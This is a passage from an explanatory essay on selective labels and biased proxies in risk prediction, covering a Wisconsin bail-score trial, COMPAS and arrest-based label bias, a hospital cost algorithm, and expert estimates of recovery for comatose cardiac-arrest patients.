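Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations for the lack of any effect. First, the PSA may have predicted risk poorly in Dane County, where defendants rated at high risk of missing court did so only slightly more often than those rated at low risk. Second, the bail decision itself may have made little difference to how defendants behaved. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under one bail decision, such as a signature bond, but not under another, such as a small cash bail.

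If that estimate is right, it also exposes a weakness in how the interim analysis defines errors. The definition uses only one potential outcome, Y(0), which is what the defendant would do with a signature bond. Cash bail therefore counts as correct for a defendant who would offend with a signature bond, even if they would also offend after paying. In an earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used both potential outcomes. They distinguished defendants whom a stricter decision would stop from offending, those who would offend regardless, and those who would not offend in either case. These groups are closer to what a court wants to know about, but estimating them requires stronger assumptions.

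Dane County did not wait for the final results. It planned to print the score for every eligible defendant in custody from January 3, 2020, according to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019).

### Bounds for an algorithm deciding alone

The trial had no group in which the PSA made the decisions, but researchers can work out what it would have recommended in every case and compare that with what the judge did. The outcome is on record when the PSA is stricter than the judge but missing when it is more lenient.

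Suppose that in the example, the judge without the score and the algorithm disagree about 30 of the 100 defendants. The algorithm would impose cash bail on 20 people to whom the judge gave signature bonds. Of these, 16 behaved and 4 offended, so the algorithm would make 16 more false positives and 4 fewer false negatives. It would give signature bonds to the other 10, on whom the judge imposed cash bail. If all 10 would have behaved, the judge was wrong about each of them, and the algorithm makes 16 − 4 − 10 = 2 more errors than the judge overall. If all 10 would have offended, it makes 16 − 4 + 10 = 22 more.

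The range is 20 points wide, twice the share of defendants whom the algorithm would release and the judge did not. Either the judge or the algorithm is wrong about each of these people, so changing the assumption about how one of them would have behaved changes the difference between their error counts by two. The width depends on this share, so a larger trial would not narrow the range. If the share were 20% instead of 10%, the range would be 40 points wide.

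But the other half of the trial can. Suppose the algorithm would release 65 of every 100 defendants. Because of random assignment, the number of those 65 who would offend is the same in both groups, apart from chance:

- Without the score, the judge released 55 of the 65, and 11 of them offended. The other 10 are unknown, so between 11 and 21 of the 65 would offend.
- With the score, the judge released 58 of the 65, and 10 of them offended. The other 7 are unknown, so between 10 and 17 would offend.

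Both ranges must hold, so the true number is between 11 and 17. So at most 6 of the 10 unknown people in the first group would offend, and the algorithm makes between 2 and 14 more errors than the judge does without the score. This range is narrower than either group gives alone.

The estimates for the PSA are similar to these invented figures. In Shin's results, the PSA deciding alone would produce between 6.7 and 12.7 percentage points more false positives than judges without the printout. False negatives could fall by as much as 4.0 points or rise by as much as 2.0, so total errors would rise by between 2.7 and 14.7 points. The increase in false positives is statistically significant, but the increase in total errors is significant only for non-white defendants, not overall. It is uncertain whether the PSA alone would make more or fewer total errors than judges who had the printout.

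Whether judges did better than the PSA therefore depends partly on how bad unnecessary cash bail (a false positive) is. Ignoring sampling error, the bounds favor the judges if a false positive is at least about 0.6 times as bad as a false negative. After accounting for sampling error, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude this only if the ratio was at least 1.78. They tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data favored the PSA.

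The same method works for any algorithm that uses recorded information, including one that did not exist during the trial. The researchers tried it with Llama 3, an open language model from Meta. They gave the model the PSA's inputs for each defendant, told it to act as a Dane County judge and asked for a decision. Llama 3 would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judges, overall and in every racial and gender group the researchers examined. This generally did not reduce false negatives significantly. In a longer version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) also report a higher overall error rate for the model.

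Llama 3 is much less capable than current models, and the researchers used a single prompt, so we can't infer from this result how a newer model would do. Anyone with the data could test one without another trial. But a newer model would still have only a list of recorded characteristics, while the judges had a defendant and two lawyers in front of them.

### What the design requires

The calculation works only if *b* is the same in both groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but the printout must also affect defendants only through the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this single-blinding. A judge who told defendants their scores might change their behavior directly. The prosecution and defense attorneys in Dane County also had access to the printout. This is fine if they used it only to argue for a different bail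 decision, but a defense attorney might have warned a client about a high score.

Supervision may be a bigger concern. The analysis leaves out conditions such as monitoring or drug testing, which judges could add to either kind of release. The printout also recommended a level of supervision. If judges with the printout supervised some defendants more closely, fewer people with signature bonds might have offended, and *b* would be higher in that group. If closer supervision raised *b* by 2 in the example, the true fall in false positives would be 4, not 6.

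The cases must also not affect one another. The same judges decided with and without the printout, and after seeing it many times they might have begun to apply its logic from memory. That would make the two groups look more alike than if some judges had never seen a score. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make such influence less likely, and they cite reassuring evidence from Imai and colleagues that earlier cases did not affect later decisions. But even with only first arrests in the data, a judge could still remember other people's scores.

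### Why the results differ from New York

The New York simulations favored the algorithm over the judges, but the Wisconsin trial did not. Both findings can be correct because the studies tested different algorithms in different ways.

The New York algorithm learned from a very large number of local cases and could pick up complicated combinations of characteristics, while the PSA is a short points system meant for use anywhere in the United States. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that the PSA's weights appear to come from a standard regression, rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. It also reports mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than such older methods, so the type of algorithm may explain only part of the gap.

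The two studies also compared algorithms with judges differently. Kleinberg and colleagues set their algorithm to jail the same share of defendants as the judges did, so the comparison tested only how well it ranked people by risk. The PSA's recommendations followed Dane County's rules, which called for cash bail about 11 percentage points more often than judges imposed it. An algorithm this much stricter than judges will usually produce more false positives, even if it ranks defendants well.

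We can roughly separate the effect of strictness from that of poor ranking. Suppose the judges had kept their own decisions and imposed cash bail on another 10.7% of defendants at random. If a quarter of them would have offended, as about a quarter of all defendants in the data did, false negatives would have fallen by 2.7 points and false positives would have risen by 8.0. Both changes lie within the bounds for the PSA, so replacing the judges with the PSA may have been no better than having them impose extra bail at random.

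Neither of these comparisons measures what happens when a judge receives advice. In Dane County, judges rejected about a quarter of the recommendations they saw. Even a very accurate algorithm may achieve little if judges override it in the wrong cases, as most judges did in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied.

The New York study also measured a different outcome, missed court dates. The main Wisconsin results concern new criminal activity, which courts know about only through arrests and citations. This difference probably matters less than the choice of algorithm and comparison, because Ben-Michael and colleagues repeated their analysis for missed court dates and again found more false positives from the PSA alone.

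The courts also had different powers. Jail prevents a defendant from missing court, so judges who make better choices about whom to jail will reduce failures to appear. Cash bail in Dane County seems to have changed the behavior of very few people, so even perfect predictions might not have reduced crime there. This could explain why the final outcomes were so similar. It can't explain why the PSA alone produced more false positives, because the definition of a false positive doesn't depend on the effect of cash bail.

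Risk scores have had different effects in other courts. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that introducing scores in a large Texas county reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but the effect disappeared within two months. In Kentucky, judges already had risk scores when a 2011 law began recommending release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research by the economist Alex Albright, who found that lenient decisions rose by 50% for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff. Albright thinks the law changed judges' incentives, because they could now share the blame with the legislature if a defendant they released committed a crime.

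## Reoffending measured by arrest

A court records whether a released defendant comes back, but it has no comparable record of crime. The Wisconsin researchers had to rely on arrests and citations, so a defendant who committed a burglary without being caught appeared in the data as someone who had not reoffended. Some labels are therefore wrong, which is a different problem from selective labels, since every released defendant has a label.

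Studies of recidivism tools, which estimate the risk that someone will reoffend, usually compare the predictions with rearrests or new convictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.73. The six included the Public Safety Assessment and COMPAS, a commercial score from Northpointe (now Equivant). Those figures measure how well the tools rank defendants whom the police rearrested above those whom they did not, rather than how well they rank people who committed new crimes above people who did not.

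Suppose courts release 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 300 in each group commit one new offense. The police make an arrest for 40% of the offenses in the first group and 60% in the second. The records then show 120 rearrests in the first group (12%) and 180 in the second (18%). A score perfectly calibrated to arrest will rate the second group as 50% riskier than the first, although the two groups reoffend equally often.

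The mistake couldn't be detected from the arrest records, because they would look the same if 24% of the first group and 36% of the second had reoffended and the police had caught half the offenders in each. Accuracy measured against arrest can also be spurious. A score based only on group membership would have an AUROC of about 0.56 for rearrest, but 0.5, no better than chance, for reoffending. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, call systematic errors of this kind in a recorded outcome "label bias".

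### Why judge comparisons and trials do not help

Contraction, the method that simulates jailing additional defendants, uses only recorded outcomes. That was its great advantage in New York, but it doesn't help when the records are wrong. Suppose a lenient judge released all 2,000 people in the example, and researchers use the score to choose 100 of them for simulated jailing. All 100 would come from the second group, which would remove 18 rearrests, compared with about 15 if the 100 were chosen at random. The score looks 20% better than chance, but either choice would stop about 30 people from reoffending.

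A randomized trial has the same problem. Suppose judges without the score release 500 people from each group, while judges with the score release 600 from the first group and 400 from the second. There are 150 rearrests without the score and 144 with it, but 300 people reoffend in each half of the trial. Random assignment makes the two halves alike, including in how easily the police catch people, so the trial correctly estimates the effect of the score on arrests. A larger trial would estimate that effect more precisely but still wouldn't measure the effect on crime.

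This objection applies to the rearrest figures from New York and the new criminal activity figures from Wisconsin, but not to the main New York results, which concern missed court dates.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Its best-known finding, quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), was that among defendants who did not "recidivate" within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe and several academics replied that a given COMPAS score meant about the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants, which they considered the proper test.

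Both findings were correct, and later papers showed that a tool cannot satisfy both standards when rearrest rates differ between groups. In the example, suppose a tool flags 120 people in the first group and 180 in the second, and the police rearrest half of the flagged people in each. The tool has then flagged half of the people who were rearrested in each group. But it has also wrongly flagged 60 of the 880 people who were not rearrested in the first group (6.8%) and 90 of the 820 in the second (11%).

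Many people took this to mean that the gap in false positives was a harmless by-product of different rates of reoffending, although both sides had measured reoffending by rearrest. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) examined how many white defendants would need to have reoffended without being arrested for the conclusions to change. For simplicity, they assumed that there were no false arrests and the records captured all reoffending by Black defendants. Their figures can therefore be read as the extra undetected reoffending among white defendants.

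Northpointe's defense could fail if a small share of white defendants reoffended without being detected. If 4% did, COMPAS might no longer be calibrated across races, and if 7% did, it could fail the calibration test whatever those defendants' scores were. In a different statistical test, 20 undetected reoffenders would be enough for COMPAS to fail if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10. The AUROC was about 0.69 for both races, but if 12% of white defendants were undetected reoffenders, the true AUROC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84.

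ProPublica's figures are uncertain too, but correcting them is less likely to make the tool look fairer. An undetected reoffender with a high score is counted as a false positive but is a correct prediction, so correcting such cases lowers the false positive rate for white defendants, which was already the lower of the two. An undetected reoffender with a low score is a false negative, so including such cases raises the false negative rate for white defendants, which was already the higher. Fogliato and his coauthors prove that, with the Broward County figures, accounting for undetected reoffending by white defendants cannot shrink the racial gaps in both error rates at once. If 12% of white defendants were undetected reoffenders, the two races would have reoffended equally often, and for most distributions of the undetected reoffenders' scores the gaps would be larger than ProPublica reported.

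Errors in the labels can also make a fair tool look unfair. The same researchers used Pennsylvania sentencing data to build a risk score that appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk of reoffending. If 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest and no Black reoffenders had, the score could have been calibrated after all.

In the continuing argument about COMPAS, critics of fairness constraints, which force a tool to treat groups more equally, say that they make predictions less accurate and so put the public at risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that the supposed loss of accuracy is measured against rearrest, and that a constrained tool may predict actual reoffending just as well or better. They are right that accuracy on rearrest cannot show whether a constraint makes predictions of reoffending worse. But whether a constraint helps depends on how far arrests are skewed and in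 which direction, and they note that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist.

### Checking arrests against other evidence

Researchers have often assumed that arrests for violent crime are a fairly unbiased measure of offending, because the police have less discretion over whether to make them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with about 3.5 million violent incidents that police agencies in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and the records gave the offender's race whether or not an arrest followed.

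Police arrested 56% of white offenders and 42% of Black offenders. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62% against 44%) and robbery (36% against 19%), and small for murder and rape. Much of the gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, where 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, where 57% of the offenders were Black, 54% did. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. A tool trained on arrest records from both areas would tend to underestimate the risk of reoffending in Memphis, because offenders there are about half as likely to be arrested.

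For drug crimes, the bias seems to go in the opposite direction. The 2020 paper on COMPAS cites surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. No single correction for race would therefore work for all crimes, and a correction that assumed Black defendants were always over-arrested could make predictions of violence worse.

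Police reports support only a limited comparison. In 2019, victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police. Some agencies may also leave out incidents that did not end in an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look higher than they are. Because the records do not identify offenders, researchers cannot use them to see what a person did after release.

Surveys can capture crimes that the police never hear about. If a survey shows how often an offense leads to arrest, dividing the number of arrests by that rate gives the number of offenses. In the earlier example, 120 / 0.4 and 180 / 0.6 both equal 300 offenses, so the apparent difference in risk disappears.

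In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to arrest records from Harris County, Texas. For drug offenses and drunk driving, they estimated arrest rates from a national survey that asks people about their own behavior. For property and violent crimes, they used a national survey of victims. They then calculated how many offenses were missing from each demographic group's records and assigned these at random to people in the group, giving more to those with earlier arrests for the same offense.

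The researchers compared the scores that four risk tools would give to Black and white people of similar age and the same sex. When they matched people on arrests, Black people's scores were higher by only 0.5 to 2.8% of each tool's range. When they matched people on arrests plus simulated offenses, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11%, probably because the tools count only arrests and white people tend to have fewer arrests than Black people with the same number of offenses. The tools included the two parts of the Public Safety Assessment that predict new arrests. The gap grew more for the part that covers all crimes than for the one that covers only violent crimes, probably because of drug and drunk driving arrests.

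These are estimates from partly invented criminal records. No available data show how strongly undetected offenses correlate with past arrests, so Zilka and colleagues tried several assumptions. The gap between Black and white people persisted under all of them, but the results for Hispanic people varied much more. A more serious weakness is that the arrest rates are national. If the rates in Memphis and Nashville differ by a factor of two, Harris County's may also be far from the national average.

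### When more information makes predictions worse

People who build predictive models usually include every variable that improves accuracy. When the label is biased, this can make predictions of the true outcome worse. Suppose police make an arrest for 60% of offenses in one neighborhood and 30% in another, and residents of both commit an average of five offenses each over some period. Two people, one from each neighborhood, have three past arrests each. The person from the first neighborhood has probably committed about five offenses, and the person from the second about ten.

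If people's offending tends to move halfway back toward the average, we should expect five more offenses from the first person and 7.5 from the second, leading to three arrests for the first and 2.25 for the second. A model that uses neighborhood will correctly give the first person a higher risk of arrest, although the second is likely to commit more crimes. A model that uses only past arrests will give them the same score, which is closer to the truth about their offending.

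Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a general rule from this. Suppose that, among people who are alike on all the other variables in the model, higher values of a variable go with more of the proxy but less of the true outcome, or the reverse. Leaving that variable out will then improve predictions of the true outcome. They prove this for squared error when the variable has a linear effect on the prediction. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise, more information generally helps.

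Arrest records can show how a variable relates to arrest, but not how it relates to crime. The researchers had no record of crime either, so they used data on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county to simulate future offending under a range of assumptions. Adding whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area made predictions of offending worse if people arrested there were assumed to be less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests. It made predictions better if those people were assumed to be sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The simulation can show a developer how the choice to include this variable depends on the assumptions, but not which assumption is true.

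### A proxy that researchers could replace

Hospitals have had a similar problem, but in their case researchers could measure the error. Many US health systems use algorithms to choose patients for programs that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programs are meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithms typically predict the cost of a patient's care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores that one widely used algorithm gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

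The algorithm was fair when judged by its label, cost, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the program, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients (4.8 against 3.8), as well as higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. The hospital's patients were all insured, but care for Black patients still cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because Black patients faced more barriers to care and had less trust in it. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

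To see how much this mattered, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors made most of the final enrollment decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with the same score.

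Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same kind of data but with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients (its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model), but that matters little if the purpose of the program is to help sick people.

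This repair was possible because the hospital had recorded illness separately from cost, in diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings, and the researchers could link those records to each patient's score. They also knew what the algorithm was predicting, which outsiders often cannot find out about a commercial product. Their measure of illness is still imperfect, because someone who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses as well as lower costs. The true gap in health may therefore be larger than the one they found.

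Health records were useful even for a model that still predicted cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital data to compare a 150-variable model with a 128-variable model that left out past costs and demographic information. The smaller model found more patients with serious health needs at every program size. The researchers could confirm this only because they had health data.

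Some of the same researchers drew on this experience to write *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organizations (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021). They recommend writing down what an algorithm should ideally predict and what it actually predicts, then testing it against the best available measure of the ideal target. They warn that routine accuracy checks will not reveal a badly chosen label, as happened with the cost algorithm. They list arrests and convictions among the distorted proxies to which similar solutions apply.

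That seems optimistic for crime, which has no equivalent of a blood test. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a partial check, which is to test whether COMPAS predicts rearrest any better than it predicts something irrelevant, such as whether a defendant is under 25. If it doesn't, the score may be doing little more than picking out young people. Passing the test wouldn't show that the score is right about crime, because the test treats rearrest as the legitimate outcome, which the paper calls debatable.

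A closer equivalent of the hospital's health records would be confidential reports from a sample of released defendants about their own offenses. Even a sample too small to train a model could help a developer decide which variables to leave out. Criminologists have run self-report studies for decades, but mainly with young people in particular places, and the results depend on what participants are willing to admit.

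## Coma after cardiac arrest: asking experts what would have happened

When a comatose patient dies after doctors withdraw life support, nobody knows whether the patient would have woken with more time. By contrast, a confidential survey can uncover crimes that the police missed, because the offenders know what they did.

More than 150,000 Americans enter the hospital each year after resuscitation from cardiac arrest, according to Schoeffer and colleagues. Many are in a coma because their brains went without oxygen. Over the next few days, doctors use examinations, brain scans and recordings of the brain's electrical activity to judge whether the patient can wake. If the doctors see no chance of this, most families choose to withdraw life support.

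### How a prognosis makes itself come true

In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2022) imagine a 62-year-old man, Hans, whose tests after a cardiac arrest suggest severe brain damage. His doctor and family withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may have been reasonable, but the prognosis was a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that makes itself come true, so if it was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake.

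These are selective labels again, but they are harder to notice than in the bail data. A jailed defendant's record is obviously missing the outcome, while Hans's record contains a death, which looks like confirmation that the doctors were right.

Suppose 100 patients have the same alarming brain scan. Doctors withdraw life support from 90 of them, who all die, and two of the other ten wake. A model trained on these records will predict a 2% chance of recovery for such patients. If nine of the 90 would have woken with continued support, the true chance is 11%. If doctors then use the model and withdraw support from anyone whose predicted chance is below 5%, the next 100 patients with this scan will all die, and a model retrained on their records will predict a 0% chance.

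*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. In the example, ignoring the 90 deaths altogether would leave two recoveries among ten patients, or 20%. That estimate is too high because doctors continued support for the patients who looked most likely to wake.

Checking a model's accuracy after hospitals adopt it may not reveal the harm either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that used to offer radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. It now offers the treatment only to those who a model predicts will live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumors, but fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy.

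Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow tumors and 40 with fast ones survived for six months. Under the new policy, 60 patients with slow tumors still survive, but only 20 with fast ones do. Using the model has led to 20 more deaths, yet its AUROC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71 because more of the patients it ranked low have died.

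A calibration check would detect the change, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast tumors and only 20% of them now survive. But a model that saves lives also becomes miscalibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed nothing, and so was useless for their decisions. Their proofs cover a simple case in which a hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature.

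Random assignment does not show how patients would have fared if doctors had not withdrawn life support. Santos-Miranda, Glassl and colleagues (2026), in *Young ERC Resuscitation Science Masterclass Journal Club article*, discuss a reanalysis of a trial that compared two heart-rhythm drugs, amiodarone and lidocaine, with a placebo. Doctors withdrew support from 14% of patients on amiodarone and 14.5% of those on lidocaine, but only 10.8% of those on the placebo. Nearly 94% of the patients whose support was withdrawn died, compared with 28% of the others. In the conventional analysis, neither drug significantly improved survival. Under other assumptions about what would have happened without withdrawal, the estimated benefits were larger, especially for amiodarone.

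### Thirty-eight experts and 1,431 patients

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, 2025) tried to replace the missing outcomes with expert estimates. They used records of 2,391 comatose patients treated at one US hospital after cardiac arrest between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left the hospital alive, which the researchers counted as a good outcome even if the patients depended on others for care. Another 340 either left the hospital still unresponsive or met the criteria for brain death.

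No one can know how the other 1,431 patients would have fared under full treatment. Doctors had withdrawn or limited support for 867 of them because they expected a poor neurological recovery. The remaining 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included this second group because doctors might have held back aggressive treatment, such as an artificial kidney, without recording the decision.

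The share of all patients with the potential for a good outcome is between 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have recovered, and 86%, if all of them could have. Most research on cardiac arrest assumes that no such patients could have recovered. Elmer and colleagues consider the range too wide to be useful, particularly since doctors demand very high accuracy from tests that might lead them to withdraw support.

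The researchers recruited 38 international experts. Each satisfied at least two of three criteria: caring for more than 150 patients after cardiac arrest, publishing more than three relevant papers in three years, and playing a leading role in a large trial. The experts met by video in groups of three or four. A presenter took them through each case, showed them the original brain scans and electrical recordings, and answered questions from the patient's health record.

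Each expert then independently estimated "this patient's probability of regaining consciousness and surviving hospital discharge" if "life-sustaining therapies had been continued." They chose from seven levels: 0% (no chance), up to 1% (trivial), over 1% to 5% (very small), over 5% to 10% (small), over 10% to 25% (moderate), over 25% to 50% (good) and over 50% (more likely than not).

The reviews took 1,032 expert-hours and produced 4,381 estimates. The table shows how often the experts on a case gave estimates on the same side of three thresholds.

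| Chance of recovery | All experts below | Experts split | All experts at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 (36.2%) | 686 (47.9%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% | 988 (69.0%) | 373 (26.1%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% | 1,228 (85.8%) | 185 (12.9%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The study is best known for finding that in 63.8% of cases, at least one expert saw a 1% or greater chance of recovery. That figure is the sum of the 47.9% of cases in which some experts put the chance at 1% or more and others put it lower, and the 15.9% in which all of them put it at 1% or more. The researchers chose 1% as the threshold because medical professionals in an earlier international survey had considered it clinically relevant.

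The 63.8% figure is not the share of patients who would have recovered. Of 100 patients with a 1% chance of recovery, about 99 will not recover, and the median estimate in the study was below 1%. The figure also depends on the size of the panel. If each expert independently had a 30% chance of seeing some hope in a case, at least one of three experts would do so in 66% of cases, and at least one of six in 88%. The estimates also don't show that any particular decision was wrong, because a family can reasonably refuse further intensive care when the chance of recovery is small but real.

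The experts' disagreement is harder to dismiss. In 45.7% of cases their answers were at least two levels apart, and in 18.9% at least three. Three experts were consistently more pessimistic or optimistic than their colleagues, but leaving them out did not significantly change the results.

### What the repeated and seeded cases can show

As one of two checks on the reviews, the researchers showed 34 cases to the same experts again at least a year later, without telling them the cases were repeats. Half or more of the repeated ratings were identical to the originals, and most of the others were within about one level. This is good evidence that the ratings were reliable, but they could still be wrong, because an expert who is always too pessimistic would also be consistent.

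The second check used seeded cases, which have known answers and are mixed, unmarked, with the others. The researchers added 30 patients who had recovered and hid their outcomes. The median rating for these patients was the highest level, which meant that recovery was more likely than not, and no expert rated any of them below the 25% to 50% range.

So the experts can recognize patients who are going to do well, but this is weak evidence that their estimates are accurate for the patients we need them for. The experts saw information on the survivors up to hospital discharge, which may have included clear signs of improvement. They had no such information for a patient who died on the third day. The seeded patients had also all recovered, so an expert who rated everyone highly would have passed. Adding some of the 340 patients with known poor outcomes would have tested for that.

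Even then, the check would be weak for small probabilities, which make up most of the estimates. Suppose the experts gave 30 patients a 1% chance of recovering, all 30 stayed on life support, and none recovered. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true chance could still be almost 10%. Ruling out a chance above 1% would take about 300 such patients with no recoveries. But patients with such poor prospects rarely stay on life support, which is why the researchers needed experts.

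The experts also knew that the 1,431 patients had died. People tend to find an outcome more predictable once they know it, which may have lowered the experts' estimates. They had also trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw support and patients then die, so they had received little feedback on their pessimistic predictions. Elmer and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that they cannot reliably assess the experts' calibration in most cases. So it may not be safe to label as hopeless even the 518 cases in which every expert saw less than a 1% chance.

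### Ten ways to fill in the labels

Anyone training a model must still decide how to handle patients whose outcomes are unknown. Schoeffer and colleagues tried ten methods on a similar set of 2,676 patients, 1,650 of whom had unknowable outcomes. Four methods used only hospital records, and six also used the experts' estimates. The last column of the table shows the share of patients with unknown outcomes whom each model gave a 1% or lower chance of recovery.

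| Method for patients with unknown outcomes | Main assumption | Chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | Outcomes are missing at random | 30.1% |
| Leave them out, but give similar known patients more weight | Records capture everything that affected the doctors' decisions | 31.0% |
| Label them all as not recovering | Every withdrawal was correct | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar known patient | Similar records mean similar prospects | 23.4% |
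| Use every expert estimate separately | All experts deserve equal weight | 6.7% |
| Use the average expert estimate | The average is meaningful | 6.9% |
| Use the highest expert estimate | The most optimistic expert is right | 0.6% |
| Use only cases where experts agree about the 1% threshold | Experts are right when they agree | 10.9% |
| Use only cases where all experts say 1% or less | Experts are right when they agree there is no hope | 43.9% |
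| Do the same, and give underrepresented patients more weight | The same, plus the assumption about records | 42.7% |

The ten models performed almost identically on patients with known outcomes, with average AUROCs between 0.921 and 0.927. They had all learned from the same known outcomes, so the usual test gave no reason to prefer one to another. But they often disagreed about the patients with unknown outcomes. For 323 of these patients (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less and another predicted more than 10%.

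The true recovery rate is unknown, so a model that is too pessimistic about every patient is hard to correct. The models also rank patients differently. One model ranked 74 patients in the bottom third for their chance of recovery, while another ranked them in the top third. For one patient, the model trained on the highest expert estimates predicted a chance of over 70%, while the model that copied similar patients' outcomes predicted less than 5%. For another patient, the model that copied outcomes gave the higher prediction of the two.

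Schoeffer and colleagues introduced the term label indeterminacy for this situation. An unknowable outcome for one past patient need not be a serious problem, because the labels are meant to produce good predictions for future patients. If all reasonable methods of assigning labels led to similar predictions, the choice between them would hardly matter. The New York bail results were fairly robust in this sense, because they shrank but did not disappear under a very pessimistic assumption about jailed defendants. In the coma data, however, the choice of method could change a model's recommendation about whether to give up on a patient.

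How bad the problem is depends on which methods count as reasonable. The two that conflict most, labeling everyone as not recovering and copying the outcome of the most similar patient whose outcome is known, alone disagree in this way about 202 patients. Few people would defend the first, because it assumes that doctors' decisions were perfect, which would leave little point in building a model to improve them. The second is also weak, because many of the sickest patients have no close match among those who stayed on support.

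Among the four methods that use expert estimates on both sides of the 1% threshold, no patient gets an estimate of 1% or less from one model and more than 10% from another. The 19.6% figure therefore probably overstates how much careful developers would disagree. But the four methods give similar results partly because they rely on the same experts, and if those experts are too pessimistic, the estimates from all four models will be too.

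### Scoring known and unknown cases separately

Schoeffer and colleagues recommend calculating the usual accuracy measures for patients with known outcomes and comparing different models' predictions for patients whose outcomes are unknown. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) also score the predictions for the second group against the experts' judgments of what would have happened.

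The researchers had 1,068 patients with known outcomes and 1,429 without. For each patient without a known outcome, they averaged the experts' estimates, counting each level as the top of its range (and the highest level as 75%). They measured the average distance between these figures and the model's predictions. Using the bottom or middle of each range made little difference to the comparison between models.

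Their own model is a small neural network. During training it minimizes

error on known outcomes + λ × average squared distance from the expert estimates,

where λ sets how much the experts count. If λ is zero, the model ignores them. A second setting gives extra weight to known patients who did not recover. The researchers trained 42 versions with different combinations of the two settings, including these three:

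| Version | AUROC (known) | Brier score (known) | Distance from experts (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate alignment with experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong alignment with experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three rank patients equally well but give very different probabilities of recovery. The first differs from the experts by 41 percentage points on average, mostly because its probabilities are much higher. The third is close to the experts, but its probabilities are far too low for patients whose outcomes are known. Since 68% of those patients recovered, giving each of them a 68% chance would produce a Brier score of about 0.22, much better than 0.407.

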